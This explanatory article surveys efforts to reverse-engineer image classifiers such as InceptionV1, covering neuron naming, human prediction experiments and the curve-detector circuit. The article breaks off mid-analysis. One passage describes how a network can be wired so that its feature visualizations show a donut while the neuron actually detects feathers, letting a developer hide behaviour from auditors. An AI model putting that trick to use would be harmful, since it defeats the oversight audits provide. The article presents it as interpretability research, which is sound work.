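# Can human-understandable algorithms explain how object-detection networks work?

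## What would it mean to explain an object-recognition network by an algorithm?

An object-recognition network is a program that takes the pixels of a photograph and outputs names for the things in it. Engineers design its overall layout and training procedure, but they don't write the rules it uses to tell a Siberian husky from an Eskimo dog. Those rules are encoded in millions of numbers, called weights, which the training procedure gradually adjusts until the outputs agree with the labels on a large set of example images. Reverse engineering the network means working back from the trained weights to a procedure that a person can state and test. Whether anyone can do this for a whole network is an open question in interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs.

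Chris Olah worded this question for a 2021 request for proposals from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. He and colleagues at OpenAI had spent years examining one image network neuron by neuron. In his text, published in *Interpretability* (Bergal and Beckstead, 2021), he asks for research towards turning trained networks into "human-understandable algorithms". His motive is safety. By reading code, programmers catch many faults that no test would reveal, and he wants auditors to be able to read networks in the same way.

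He compares the weights to the assembly instructions of a complex program. Assembly is the low-level code that a processor executes, without the variable names and comments that made the original source readable. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) adds that a network's neurons correspond roughly to a program's variables, and that anyone reading compiled code must first work out what each variable stands for. In an earlier talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah described the same two steps, understanding the neurons and then the weights that connect them.

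Unlike a compiled program, which usually has a source file that somebody wrote and could read, a trained network has no such file, so whether a readable version exists at all is an empirical question.

### From pixels to class scores

Most of the detailed case studies concern InceptionV1, a network that Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Going Deeper with Convolutions*, introduced under the name GoogLeNet. Its input is an image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers (red, green, blue) for each pixel. Its output is a score for each of 1,000 labels. In between lie 22 layers with weights, most of them convolutional, which means that a layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image. One such set of weights, together with the grid of outputs that it produces, is what this literature calls a neuron. The number that a neuron outputs at one position is its activation:

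$$a = \max\Big(0,\; b + \sum_{i,j,c} w_{i,j,c}\,x_{i,j,c}\Big)$$

Here $x$ stands for the inputs inside a small window, $i$ and $j$ for the position within the window, $c$ for the input channel (red, green or blue in the first layer, earlier neurons in later layers), $w$ for the weights and $b$ for a constant called the bias. The operation $\max(0, \cdot)$ replaces negative results with zero and is called ReLU, for rectified linear unit.

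Take a grey image, so that there is only one channel, and a window of three by three pixels with these brightness values:

| | left | middle | right |
|---|---|---|---|
| top | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| centre | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| bottom | 2 | 4 | 5 |

Let the weights be −1 down the left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right, with a bias of −5. The left column contributes −4 and the right column +18, for a sum of 14. Adding the bias gives 9, which ReLU leaves unchanged. Flipping the window left to right gives −14 − 5 = −19, which ReLU turns into 0. An evenly lit window gives −5, which also becomes 0. The neuron therefore responds to a vertical edge with the bright side on the right if the contrast is strong enough, and anyone can see this from the nine weights.

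This is no longer easy deeper in the network. Each of the 192 neurons in InceptionV1's second convolutional stage reads a three-by-three window across 64 channels, so it has 576 weights, and its inputs are the activations of other neurons rather than brightness values. To interpret a weight of 0.3 on channel 41, one has to know what channel 41 responds to. Later layers apply windows of several sizes in parallel and stack the results. Pooling steps between layers keep only the largest activation in each neighbourhood, so the grid shrinks from 112 by 112 positions after the first layer to 7 by 7 at the end. The network then averages each of the 1,024 final channels over the 49 positions, and a last set of weights turns these averages into 1,000 scores. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Based on the layer table in Szegedy et al., the whole network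 has about 6.8 million weights.

A vision transformer computes its class scores differently. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut the image into square patches, so a 224 by 224 image becomes a sequence of 196 patches, each 16 by 16 pixels. A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector, and the model adds a learned position vector to it. The sequence also includes the class token, a vector that doesn't correspond to any patch. In the smallest model, each vector has 768 numbers, and twelve layers update the whole sequence in turn. Each layer has two steps. In the first, twelve attention heads work in parallel. For every position, each head computes how relevant each position in the sequence is and brings in a weighted average of information from those positions. In the second, an MLP block, which is a small two-layer network, processes each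 vector separately. The model adds the result of each step to the existing vector instead of overwriting it, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The model then computes the class scores from the final state of the class token. Attention can carry information between any two patches from the first layer on, whereas an early convolutional neuron receives input only from a small window of the image. An explanation of a vision transformer therefore has to cover where information travels as well as what the weights do with it.

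### Naming an object and locating it

Both of these networks are image classifiers, which score each label on a fixed list. An object detector outputs a label and a rectangle, called a bounding box, for every object in the picture. *OverFeat* (2013), an early attempt to do both tasks with one network, ranks detection as the harder one. In the classification part of the ImageNet challenge, a yearly competition, every image had one correct label out of 1,000, and an entry scored if that label was among its five best guesses. The detection part had 200 classes, and an image could contain many objects or none. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) explains that detection entries lost marks for missing objects, reporting objects that weren't there, and reporting the same object twice.

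Boxes are usually judged by intersection over union (IoU), the area that two regions share divided by the area they cover together. Two 10 by 10 squares that overlap by half share 50 units and cover 150, so their IoU is 1/3, below the usual threshold of 0.5. Two such squares miss the threshold whenever one is shifted sideways from the other by more than a third of its width. The same error in pixels lowers IoU more for small objects. A 20 by 20 pixel box drawn around a 10 by 10 object is off by about five pixels on each side, which is no worse than an average human annotator, but its IoU is 100/400, or 0.25. The challenge organisers relaxed the threshold for small objects for this reason.

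Detectors often contain classifiers. For their detection entry, Szegedy and colleagues used separate methods to propose candidate regions and the Inception network to classify each one. Findings about a classifier may therefore apply to that part of a detector, but they help much less in explaining how a detector places the edges of a box or avoids reporting one dog as two. InceptionV1 averages its features over all positions just before it computes its scores, so a complete explanation of why it outputs "dog" could leave out where the dog is. Most of the evidence on human-understandable algorithms in vision networks comes from classifiers, so it has the same limit.

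### Algorithms, heat maps and parts lists

A convolutional network trained to judge depth gives an idea of what a good answer looks like. Gonçalves and Welchman gave the network pairs of images, one for each eye, and it had to work out which points in the two images showed the same spot in the world. According to *Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience* (2019), they traced the strength and sign of the trained weights and found an unexpected strategy. The network relied more on negative weights that suppress false matches than on positive weights that reward correct ones. This strategy is an algorithm because it fits in a sentence, covers every image pair, and could be the basis for a new program.

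Many popular explanations of image networks don't describe an algorithm. A heat map, for example, colours the pixels that most affected a given output. It can show that a classifier relied on the dog and not on the lawn, but not what the network computed from those pixels. A procedure that checks the arrangement of eyes and snout could highlight the same pixels as one that checks for fur.

Lists of important components are similarly incomplete as explanations. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* describes a method that scores every connection in AlexNet, the classifier that won the 2012 challenge, by its contribution to one category, and then deletes the lowest-scoring ones. For the median category, keeping 5% of the connections preserved 85% of the original score on a measure of how well the reduced network substitutes for the full one. This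 greatly narrows the search, but AlexNet has 60 million parameters, so many connections remain, and someone still has to work out what they do.

A complete record of the network's operations does not help either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, require a mechanistic explanation to describe causes inside the model and to be refutable by evidence. A record of every operation on a given image meets both conditions, as *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) acknowledges. But it treats each image separately and does not identify what the computations have in common. Szegedy and colleagues designed most of their models to a budget of 1.5 billion multiplications and additions per image, so the record for one image would have roughly that many entries.

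The neuroscientist David Marr proposed a set of levels that sorts these cases, and He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) apply it to artificial networks. They illustrate the levels with a cash register. At the computational level, it adds. At the algorithmic level, it represents numbers in decimal digits, adds the rightmost digits first and carries whenever a sum exceeds the range of one digit. At the implementation level, it consists of cogs or silicon. A claim that a set of neurons encodes some property is also at the implementation level, where they judge most interpretability work has stayed. Olah's question concerns the algorithmic level, and it requires the steps that these particular weights carry out, not just any steps that give the same answers.

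### How one would know

Olah had asked in his talk how you would "even formalize" fully understanding a single network. The 2021 text offers three tests, which apply to part of a network as well as the whole.

One is to check the network layer by layer. The researcher starts with a theory of what every neuron responds to or, where single neurons make no sense, what certain combinations of neurons respond to. Assuming the theories for one layer are right, they show that the weights into the next layer produce the features claimed there, and so on up to the output, as in a proof by induction. Unlike in a real induction, each step holds only roughly, because neurons also react weakly to things outside their description, and the test doesn't limit how much those reactions add up to over twenty layers. The descriptions may also be too loose. In a talk, Olah considers a neuron in InceptionV1 that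 fires for dog heads, and asks how anyone knows that it doesn't respond to snouts over a wide area, or to a kind of fur found only on heads. A dog detector in the next layer could use any of the three, so a casual check would accept all three descriptions.

Olah also proposes that a theory should give a reason for every weight. His example is the connection in InceptionV1 from a neuron that detects wheels to one that detects cars. The weights must be positive only at the bottom of the window, because cars have wheels at the bottom. It is easy to come up with such reasons after seeing the weights, so ideally the theory would predict weights that nobody has looked at yet, or what happens when someone changes them. Olah admits, however, that changing a weight often has no simple effect on behaviour, even in a circuit (a set of features and the weights that connect them) that one understands.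 In practice, people read only the large weights. Voss and colleagues write that too many small weights remain to inspect, and that they do not know how much of the explanation depends on them.

They also describe a case in which a summary of the weights is misleading. Some neurons in InceptionV1 respond to a boundary between fine and coarse detail, whichever side the fine detail is on. Fine detail excites these neurons in some contexts and inhibits them in others, which is possible because of the ReLU between two layers. Multiplying the weights through both layers ignores the ReLU, so the contributions cancel and fine detail appears to have no influence.

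Olah's most demanding test is to reproduce the network by writing its weights by hand from the theory alone. This makes it hard to fool oneself, because a vague theory doesn't specify what numbers to write. Success would show that the theory describes one way to do the job, but the original network might do it by other steps. Someone also has to decide how closely the copy must match the original.

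Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to the request in *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP* by proposing a different test. A researcher replaces a piece of the network with code they understand, then checks whether the network performs as well as before. The code can be any efficient function of the earlier neurons, not just a set of weights. The researcher may also compare the replacement with the original to find where they differ, which Olah's rule against consulting the original forbids. Christiano requires full recovery of performance because setting a neuron to zero may damage a network far more than training it without that neuron would. A replacement that recovers half of the lost accuracy could therefore be getting only some crude average right.

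I think this is the most useful of the four tests, because it produces a number that a sceptic can check.

 

This test can miss a neuron's rare second use, because accuracy is averaged over many images and may hardly change. "Code that one understands" is also loosely defined. A researcher who keeps patching the replacement until the accuracy matches may end up with a function as opaque as the weights it replaced. Christiano grants that this calls for judgement. He also doubts that most neurons have simple explanations, and compares them to single transistors in a computer. He writes that people can still aim to write algorithms that they fully understand and that do equally well. He leaves open whether they can succeed, since that may depend on whether people can build arbitrarily complex structures, in ways they understand, out of parts they understand.

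Olah claims rough success on his three tests for one part of InceptionV1, the curve-detecting circuit. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) built a counterpart to this circuit by hand in *Curve Circuits*. Olah wrote in 2021 that nobody had succeeded on the tests for a whole non-trivial network.

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) suspect that nobody can explain an object-recognition network by an algorithm that people could understand. Fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, and people understand those lines. The trained weights are harder to understand because they store facts about the world, which don't compress well. Three rules are enough to never lose at tic-tac-toe, but there is no comparable list for Go. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them,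 but nobody could derive these facts from a general principle. Lillicrap and Kording report that networks trained on ImageNet are hard to shrink below about 100,000 free parameters, and even the shrunken versions are unreadable. Their standard for success is a language in which programmers could write a powerful image recogniser directly, without training, which resembles Olah's handwritten network.

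Much of the disagreement is about whether an explanation has to be short. Lillicrap and Kording hold that meaningful understanding requires a compact explanation. Olah and Christiano would accept a very long one if people could check it piece by piece, as they do with large software. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) argues that more condensed descriptions look possible, since only certain sets of weights perform well on real images. But a whole network may not compress as much as some of its parts. In the early layers of vision networks, many neurons are rotated or rescaled copies of one another, and Olah estimates that this symmetry can simplify the circuits there by as much as a factor of 50. No one has shown a simplification of that size for the later layers, which would have to contain the facts about dog breeds and balloons.

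## Do single neurons respond to things that people can name?

Olah's layer-by-layer test and any attempt to interpret the weights both start from a theory of what each neuron responds to. But training doesn't guarantee that single neurons represent anything. A network could label images correctly while representing "dog" across two hundred neurons, none of which makes sense alone.

### Finding what excites a neuron

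The simplest way to study a neuron is to run a large set of images through the network, rank them by how strongly the neuron fires, and look at the highest-ranked ones. If the first fifty images all contain lamps, the neuron may be a lamp detector. A convolutional neuron has an activation at every position, so researchers rank the images by its largest or average activation.

A picture with a lamp in it usually also has a table and a wall, so a neuron's response to the picture doesn't show which of them it responds to. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) took the images that activated each neuron most strongly and made about 5,000 copies of each. They covered an 11 by 11 pixel patch in a different place on each copy and recorded how much the neuron's activation changed. They then averaged the results over each neuron's images to get the size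 of the region it uses. In the last convolutional stage of their network, each neuron can receive input from a square 195 pixels wide, but the neurons typically depended on a region about 72 pixels wide.

Covering patches doesn't help much with things that always appear together. Dog eyes come with dog faces, as Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) point out in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, so a list of dog photographs may fit an eye neuron and a face neuron equally well. Feature visualization tries to get around this by building an image from scratch. It starts from random noise $x$, computes how a small change to each pixel would change the neuron's activation $a(x)$, and moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises it:

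$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\nabla_x\, a(x)$$

Here $\nabla_x\, a(x)$ is the gradient, the list of those effects for all pixels, and $\eta$ is the step size. The procedure repeats this step many times. Training uses the same calculus but changes the weights instead of the images.

For the edge neuron with nine weights in the previous section, the gradient equals the weights. Each step darkens the left column (weight −1), brightens the right column (weight +1) and leaves the middle column unchanged (weight 0). The result is a black stripe on the left, a white stripe on the right and leftover noise between them. This only works if the starting noise makes the neuron fire, because otherwise ReLU outputs zero and the gradient is also zero.

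For neurons deeper in the network, plain gradient ascent tends to produce noisy patterns that excite the neuron but don't resemble anything recognisable. Researchers therefore shift and rotate the image slightly between steps, or add terms that favour natural-looking pictures. These measures make the pictures much easier to interpret, but part of what the pictures show then comes from the researcher's choices, not from the neuron. The human studies below all use a version of the method that Olah and coworkers published in 2017, which includes such measures.

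### Matching neurons with words

Zhou and his coauthors compared two networks with the same layout as AlexNet, one trained to classify objects in 1.3 million ImageNet photographs and the other trained to classify scenes, such as bedrooms and art galleries, in 2.4 million photographs. The scene network's training labels didn't include any objects. For each neuron, crowd workers looked at the 60 images that activated it most strongly, cropped to the region that activated it. They wrote down a common theme, marked the images that didn't fit it, and said whether the theme was, for example, a colour, a texture, an object part or an object.

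In each layer, about 60% of the neurons had a theme that fitted more than three quarters of their images. Early layers had more neurons for colours and simple elements, and later layers had more for objects. Surprisingly, the scene network had more object neurons than the network trained on objects. In its last convolutional stage, fifteen neurons responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps, each to a different kind. Zhou and colleagues also counted how often each object was the best clue to a scene. These counts correlated at 0.84 with the number of neurons for each object, whereas the objects' frequency correlated at 0.54. This suggests that neurons come to respond to a nameable thing when it is useful for the task, although a correlation can't prove it.

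The remaining 40% or so of neurons had no theme that passed, even though the test was lenient. A neuron could pass when a dozen of the 60 images that activated it most did not fit the theme, and nobody checked the images that activated it less. In the last stage of the scene network, 115 of the 256 neurons did not detect objects. Zhou and colleagues could not rule out that the network combines its object neurons with some other code based on textures or parts.

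Crowd workers are slow, so the same research group automated the naming. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, put together a dataset called Broden from images that already had labels for objects, parts, materials, textures and scenes, mostly pixel by pixel. They also generated a colour label for every pixel, using eleven common colour names. Their procedure takes one neuron $k$ and one concept $c$ at a time:

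1. Run all the images through the network and record the neuron's activation at every position.
2. Choose a threshold that the activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the dataset.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the image and mark the area above the threshold. Call this mask $M_k(x)$.
4. Compare the mask with $L_c(x)$, the area that carries the concept's label, over all images labelled for that kind of concept:

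$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

This is the same ratio used to score bounding boxes, except that the areas are summed over many images before dividing. The neuron is named after its best-scoring concept if the score is above 0.04.

The threshold of 0.04 is far below the 0.5 that a bounding box has to reach. Much of the gap comes from the second step, which keeps the mask small. If lamps covered 5% of all positions, a mask that covered 0.5% could score at most 0.1, even if it lay entirely on lamps, and a randomly placed mask would score about 0.005. A neuron at exactly 0.04 would have 42% of its mask on lamps and the other 58% elsewhere. Its response would clearly be related to lamps, but "lamp" would be a poor description of when it fires.

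Bau's team checked the automatic names on AlexNet trained on scenes. They first picked the neurons for which raters agreed with a description a person had written earlier. For these neurons, new raters saw 15 images with the active patches highlighted and judged whether a phrase, either the human description or the automatic name, described most of them.

| Convolutional layer | Neurons with an agreed human description | Human description accepted | Automatic name accepted |
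|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

Even in the best layer, the automatic name failed for 29% of the neurons that people could describe, and in the first layer it failed for 63%. Of all 256 neurons in the fifth layer, only about 54% had both an agreed description and an acceptable automatic name. Bau and colleagues attribute the first-layer failures to Broden's vocabulary, which has few words for simple patterns. If the right word is missing, the procedure picks the nearest one. It named one neuron "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines", and anyone who relied on that name to interpret a circuit would wrongly expect the circuit to involve roads.

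In a test by Bau and colleagues, single neurons matched more human concepts than random mixtures of neurons did. The comparison matters because people can find a theme in almost any set of pictures, and researchers had earlier claimed that a random mixture is as easy to interpret as a single neuron. Bau and colleagues treated the 256 activations in the fifth layer as coordinates in a space with 256 dimensions, one axis for each neuron, and rotated the axes at random, so that each new axis was a mixture of all the old neurons. The rotation loses no information, because the next layer could undo it and the network would classify exactly as well as before. If concepts lay in every direction, the new axes would have matched about as many of them as the old ones, but they matched 80% fewer. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a follow-up, also concludes that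 neurons are more interpretable than an arbitrary set of axes would be.

This is good evidence that the names reflect more than the judgment of the person choosing them. However, it compares neurons only with random directions, and some carefully chosen directions might be easier to name than the neurons are. This matters for neurons with several unrelated triggers, such as one that Bau and colleagues found in GoogLeNet, which fired for white ellipsoids and for jets. A network also doesn't need nameable neurons to work well. Adding batch normalization, a common training aid, raised the accuracy of their AlexNet from 50.0% to 50.5% but sharply reduced the number of concepts that its neurons matched.

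### Can people predict what a neuron will do?

When people name a neuron after the images that activate it most strongly, the name is only a hypothesis, because they chose it after seeing those images. If they understand the neuron, they should be able to predict its response to new images. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, defines the usefulness of an explanation as people's accuracy at such predictions with the explanation minus their accuracy without it.

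In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran the first such test on neurons inside a network, using InceptionV1. Participants saw nine images that strongly excited a neuron and nine that produced low activation, and had to pick which of two new photographs excited the neuron more. In one condition, the eighteen reference images were feature visualizations. In another, they were ordinary photographs from ImageNet, which were intended as a simple baseline.

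The ten participants in the first experiment chose correctly in 82% of trials with synthetic feature visualizations and 92% with photographs. Their correct answers were also almost four seconds faster with photographs. Participants without reference images scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. A second experiment with 23 people found a wider gap, with 72% correct for feature visualizations and 91% for photographs. Experts in neural networks did no better than laypeople.

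These results count against the common suspicion that published feature visualizations look convincing because researchers pick the best ones. Participants were only slightly more accurate on neurons that the method's inventors had singled out as interpretable than on randomly chosen ones, and the difference was not significant. However, Borowski and colleagues made the task as easy as they could, since participants only had to tell a photograph that activated the neuron most strongly from one that activated it least.

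A supporter of feature visualization could still object that photographs help participants choose correctly without showing them exactly what the neuron responds to. If a neuron responds to dog eyes, a participant who believes it responds to dog faces will still pick the right photograph. Synthetic images are meant to separate the two. Zimmermann, Borowski and their coauthors designed their 2021 experiment to address this objection. They took a photograph that strongly excites a neuron and made two copies, each with a square of 90 by 90 pixels covered up. In one copy the square sat where it reduced the activation most, and in the other where it reduced it least. Participants had to say which copy still excited the neuron more. Someone who knows what causes the response should be able to tell which square reduces it more.

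The test had five groups of 50 crowd workers. The group with no reference images got 60% right, so the test pictures alone gave some clue to the answer. The group shown feature visualizations got about 67% right, and the groups shown ordinary photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the crucial patch scored within a point of that. Two authors who took the test scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowd workers. A rule that always chose the copy whose square hid the less varied part of the picture got 63% right without using any information about the neuron.

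The synthetic images therefore had no visible advantage on the task where the argument for them is strongest. Each square covered about a sixth of the picture, so the experiment would not detect knowledge of finer details, such as the difference between an eye and the skin around it, a limit that Zimmermann and colleagues accept. They also found that people did very well on a few neurons and barely better than chance on most, so the 67% average is compatible with people properly understanding a minority of neurons.

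### Larger and newer networks

Newer networks might be easier to interpret than InceptionV1, which dates from 2014. Larger networks have more neurons, so fewer of them may have to serve several purposes. Networks trained on more data also make errors more like people's, so they may use more human-like features. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested both ideas with the two-photograph task. It compared nine networks, from GoogLeNet (another name for InceptionV1) with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. More than 1,900 crowd workers gave over 130,000 responses about 767 randomly chosen neurons.

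No network's neurons were easier to interpret than GoogLeNet's. With photographs as references, people scored around 80% on every network, but somewhat lower on the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, than on the oldest. They scored lower with feature visualizations than with photographs on every network where the team tried both. The team did not test the transformers this way, because there was no generally accepted way to make visualizations for them. GoogLeNet's high ranking seems to conflict with Bau and colleagues, who ranked it below the newer ResNet. But they counted how many different concepts the last convolutional layer matched, and a wider layer can match more. When they tripled the width of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the count went up. A network can therefore detect more things that people can name without its average neuron becoming more predictable.

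The most damaging result came when the team tested two versions of a network called ResNet-50 with less extreme photographs. These came from the 99th percentile of a neuron's activations, which is still very high. In a collection of 1.2 million images, only 12,000 would excite the neuron more. People's accuracy dropped steeply when their reference images were photographs, and almost to chance when they were feature visualizations. At the 95th and 85th percentiles people did worse still. Neurons that were easy to predict with the most extreme photographs were not reliably easy to predict with less extreme ones.

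A neuron might do one job when it fires very strongly and another when it fires moderately, in which case references from the top of its range wouldn't explain what it does in the middle. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for separate peaks in the distribution of activations and found a single peak that tapers off smoothly. This makes a clean split unlikely, but several uses could also blend into one smooth curve. Whatever the cause, people can't yet compute with a variable they understand only at its highest values. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants an algorithm, because the next layer receives the moderate activations as well as the extreme ones.

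Testing people is expensive. The same authors estimated that covering all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 neurons would take 200,000 responses and cost about 25,000 dollars. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with DreamSim, a model that estimates how similar two images look to people. Let $s(q,E)$ be the average similarity between a new photograph $q$ and a set of reference images $E$. The machine first works out how much closer each photograph is to the exciting references $E^+$ than to the others, $E^-$:

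$$\Delta(q) = s(q,E^+) - s(q,E^-)$$

It then compares the photograph that really excites the neuron, $q^+$, with the one that doesn't, $q^-$, and turns the difference into a probability of choosing correctly:

$$p = \sigma\big(\alpha\,[\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-)]\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant $\alpha$, the method's only free parameter, sets the machine's confidence. The team fitted it to human answers for 5% of the neurons in the 2023 study. DreamSim's training also included people's judgements of how similar two images are. A neuron's score is the average of $p$ over 20 such tasks.

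The scores correlated with human accuracy at 0.80 across neurons, near the ceiling of 0.82 set by noise in the human data. The team then used the machine to predict the 42 easiest and 42 hardest untested neurons in each of two networks, before testing them on people. People found the first group easier than random neurons and the second group harder. This result is much stronger support for the method than the correlation alone. Zimmermann and colleagues then scored over 70 million neurons in 835 vision models and found that more accurate models tend to have less interpretable neurons.

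A high score means that the images that activate a neuron most strongly look alike and differ from those that activate it most weakly. The score doesn't name what the images have in common, and because it copies the easy version of the human test, it doesn't cover moderate activations. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes a finer set of automatic measures. One estimates how clearly a neuron's example images share a theme, and another estimates whether the images contain several distinct meanings. The paper also compares the measures with human judgement in user studies.

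### How feature visualizations can mislead

The experiments with people measure how much feature visualizations help. They can't tell whether an image that looks clear is also true. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks in which it is false. They took InceptionV1 and added a neuron $A$ that responds to feathers in photographs but has the feature visualization of a donut neuron. The trick needs a small classifier $E$, which looks at the input and outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a feature visualization in progress. This is easy to learn, because the visualization starts as noise and never looks like a photograph. With $F$ for the feather neuron, $D$ for the donut neuron and a large constant $k$, the wiring amounts to

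$$A = \max(0,\; D - kE) + \max\big(0,\; F - k(1-E)\big)$$

For a photograph, $E$ is 1, so the first term is zero and $A$ equals $F$. During feature visualization, $E$ is 0, so the second term is zero and $A$ equals $D$, and following the gradient produces a picture of a donut. Geirhos's team did this to every neuron in the last layer, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A second method, which needs no classifier, made the visualizations of all 512 neurons in one layer of a ResNet-50 nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy.

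A company could use this to hide something from an auditor who relies on feature visualizations. Ordinary networks aren't deliberately built with such a trap, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an unmodified InceptionV1. If the visualization of the "cat" output neuron explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same neurons in the layers before it as a photograph of a cat does. They measured this on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The result was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third.

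Some mismatch in the earliest layers would be harmless, since a synthetic cat need not have the colours and edges of a real one. But the mismatch continued into layers where, according to Olah and his coworkers, neurons respond to parts of objects. For reverse engineering, this is a worse problem than a mediocre score with human participants, because an image that reaches the right output through the wrong intermediate neurons misleads us about the algorithm's steps. However, the check covered only output neurons, while the detailed case studies are mostly about neurons in the middle of the network.

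Geirhos and colleagues also proved that refining feature visualization cannot make it reliable in general. The method looks for the input at which a function is highest, which reveals very little about the function's other values. For example, $x^{10}$ and $1-(1-x)^{10}$ both rise steadily from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$, but at $x = 0.5$ the first is about 0.001 and the second about 0.999. They showed that, for neural networks in general, knowing only the two extreme inputs and their values does not guarantee better predictions of the other values than always guessing the midpoint between the two extreme values. This guarantee is missing even for much simpler functions, such as the edge neuron. That neuron also fires for a single bright pixel in its right column on a black background, which nobody could tell from a picture of its ideal edge.

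The proof concerns the worst case, and trained neurons are evidently not that bad, since Borowski's participants reached 82%. But it does mean that a clear picture is not sufficient evidence. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualization to form hypotheses but not to confirm them, and always together with real images, although other researchers have found ways to manipulate those as well. Confirmation has to come from other evidence, such as the weights that feed the neuron. Researchers have taken this approach furthest for the neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to curves.

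## How does one network detect curves, and can the method be rebuilt by hand?

Layer 3b of InceptionV1, an early layer with only four others between it and the pixels, contains ten neurons that respond to curved lines and boundaries. Each neuron responds most strongly to a curve at one orientation, such as the top of an arch or the left side of a ring, and its response fades as the curve turns away. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) puts the radius of these curves at around 60 pixels, a little over a quarter of the width of the image. ImageNet has labels for dogs, clocks and cars but none for curves, so the network was not directly trained to detect them.

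Most researchers agree that neurons in the first layer detect edges, but many doubt that later neurons detect ears or faces. Olah's team chose curves for its most detailed study because they fall between these two cases. Curves are also easy to draw, which allows controlled tests, and the layer with the curve detectors, 3b, is early enough for a person to trace every connection back to the image.

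### What makes the curve neurons fire

The team distinguished four claims involved in saying that a neuron detects curves. The causality claim is that curves themselves make the neuron fire, rather than something that usually accompanies them. The generality claim is that it responds to curves of many sizes, colours and textures. The purity claim is that it has no second, unrelated function. The family claim is that the ten neurons together cover every orientation.

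Causality needs a test because the photographs that excite a neuron can fit more than one explanation. The team studied neuron 379 in the layer (3b:379) most closely. Many of the photographs that excite it most strongly show clocks, so they would fit a clock detector as well as a curve detector. Feature visualization produced curves every time, even when the team added a term that rewarded variety among the images. Geirhos and his coauthors have shown that a clear synthetic image can mislead, so it helps that the team also worked out why particular photographs excited the neuron. They multiplied each output of the previous layer by its weight to get that output's share of the neuron's value before ReLU. Using these shares, they traced the neuron's response to the curves in the photographs, so a clock excites 3b:379 because of its round rim.

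Purity is harder to establish, because a second function could hide among the weaker activations. The neuron fires in only 11% of cases, and strong activations are much rarer than weak ones. The average value before ReLU is about −200. The team sampled photographs from the whole range, including the negative values that ReLU normally hides:

| Value before ReLU | What the photographs tend to show |
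|---|---|
| Strongly positive | Curves like those in the neuron's feature visualization |
| Weakly positive | Imperfect curves, for example too flat or slightly off the right orientation |
| Near zero | Straight lines, images without arcs, some curves about 45 degrees off |
| Strongly negative | Curves more than 45 degrees off |

This is a gradual scale with curves at both ends, as one would expect from a neuron with a single function. To check this, Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 photographs by hand, drawn equally from each band of activation, without seeing the activations. He put each photograph into one of four groups: a curve at the right orientation, an imperfect curve, no curve, or a curve at an opposing orientation. The groups separated cleanly by activation. This is better evidence than top-ranked images because it covers the moderate activations that people in Zimmermann and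 colleagues' experiments could not predict. But it comes from one person, who knew the hypothesis, and from one neuron out of ten.

The weakest activations remain a problem. When 3b:379 fires at all, it usually fires weakly, and many photographs in that range have no curve that Cammarata could find. Simply counting photographs would make the neuron look like a poor curve detector. But an activation of 500 affects the next layer more than an activation of 5, so the team weighted each case by its activation. If $p(a)$ is how often the activation $a$ occurs, and $q_c(a)$ is the fraction of photographs at that activation with label $c$, the share of the neuron's average output that comes from label $c$ is

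$$S_c = \frac{\sum_a a\,p(a)\,q_c(a)}{\sum_a a\,p(a)}$$

Suppose a neuron outputs 100 in 9% of cases, 500 in 1%, and zero in the rest. If curves make up 40% of the first group and 90% of the second, they account for 45% of the cases in which the neuron fires but 58% of its total output, because each strong activation adds five times as much to the total as a weak one.

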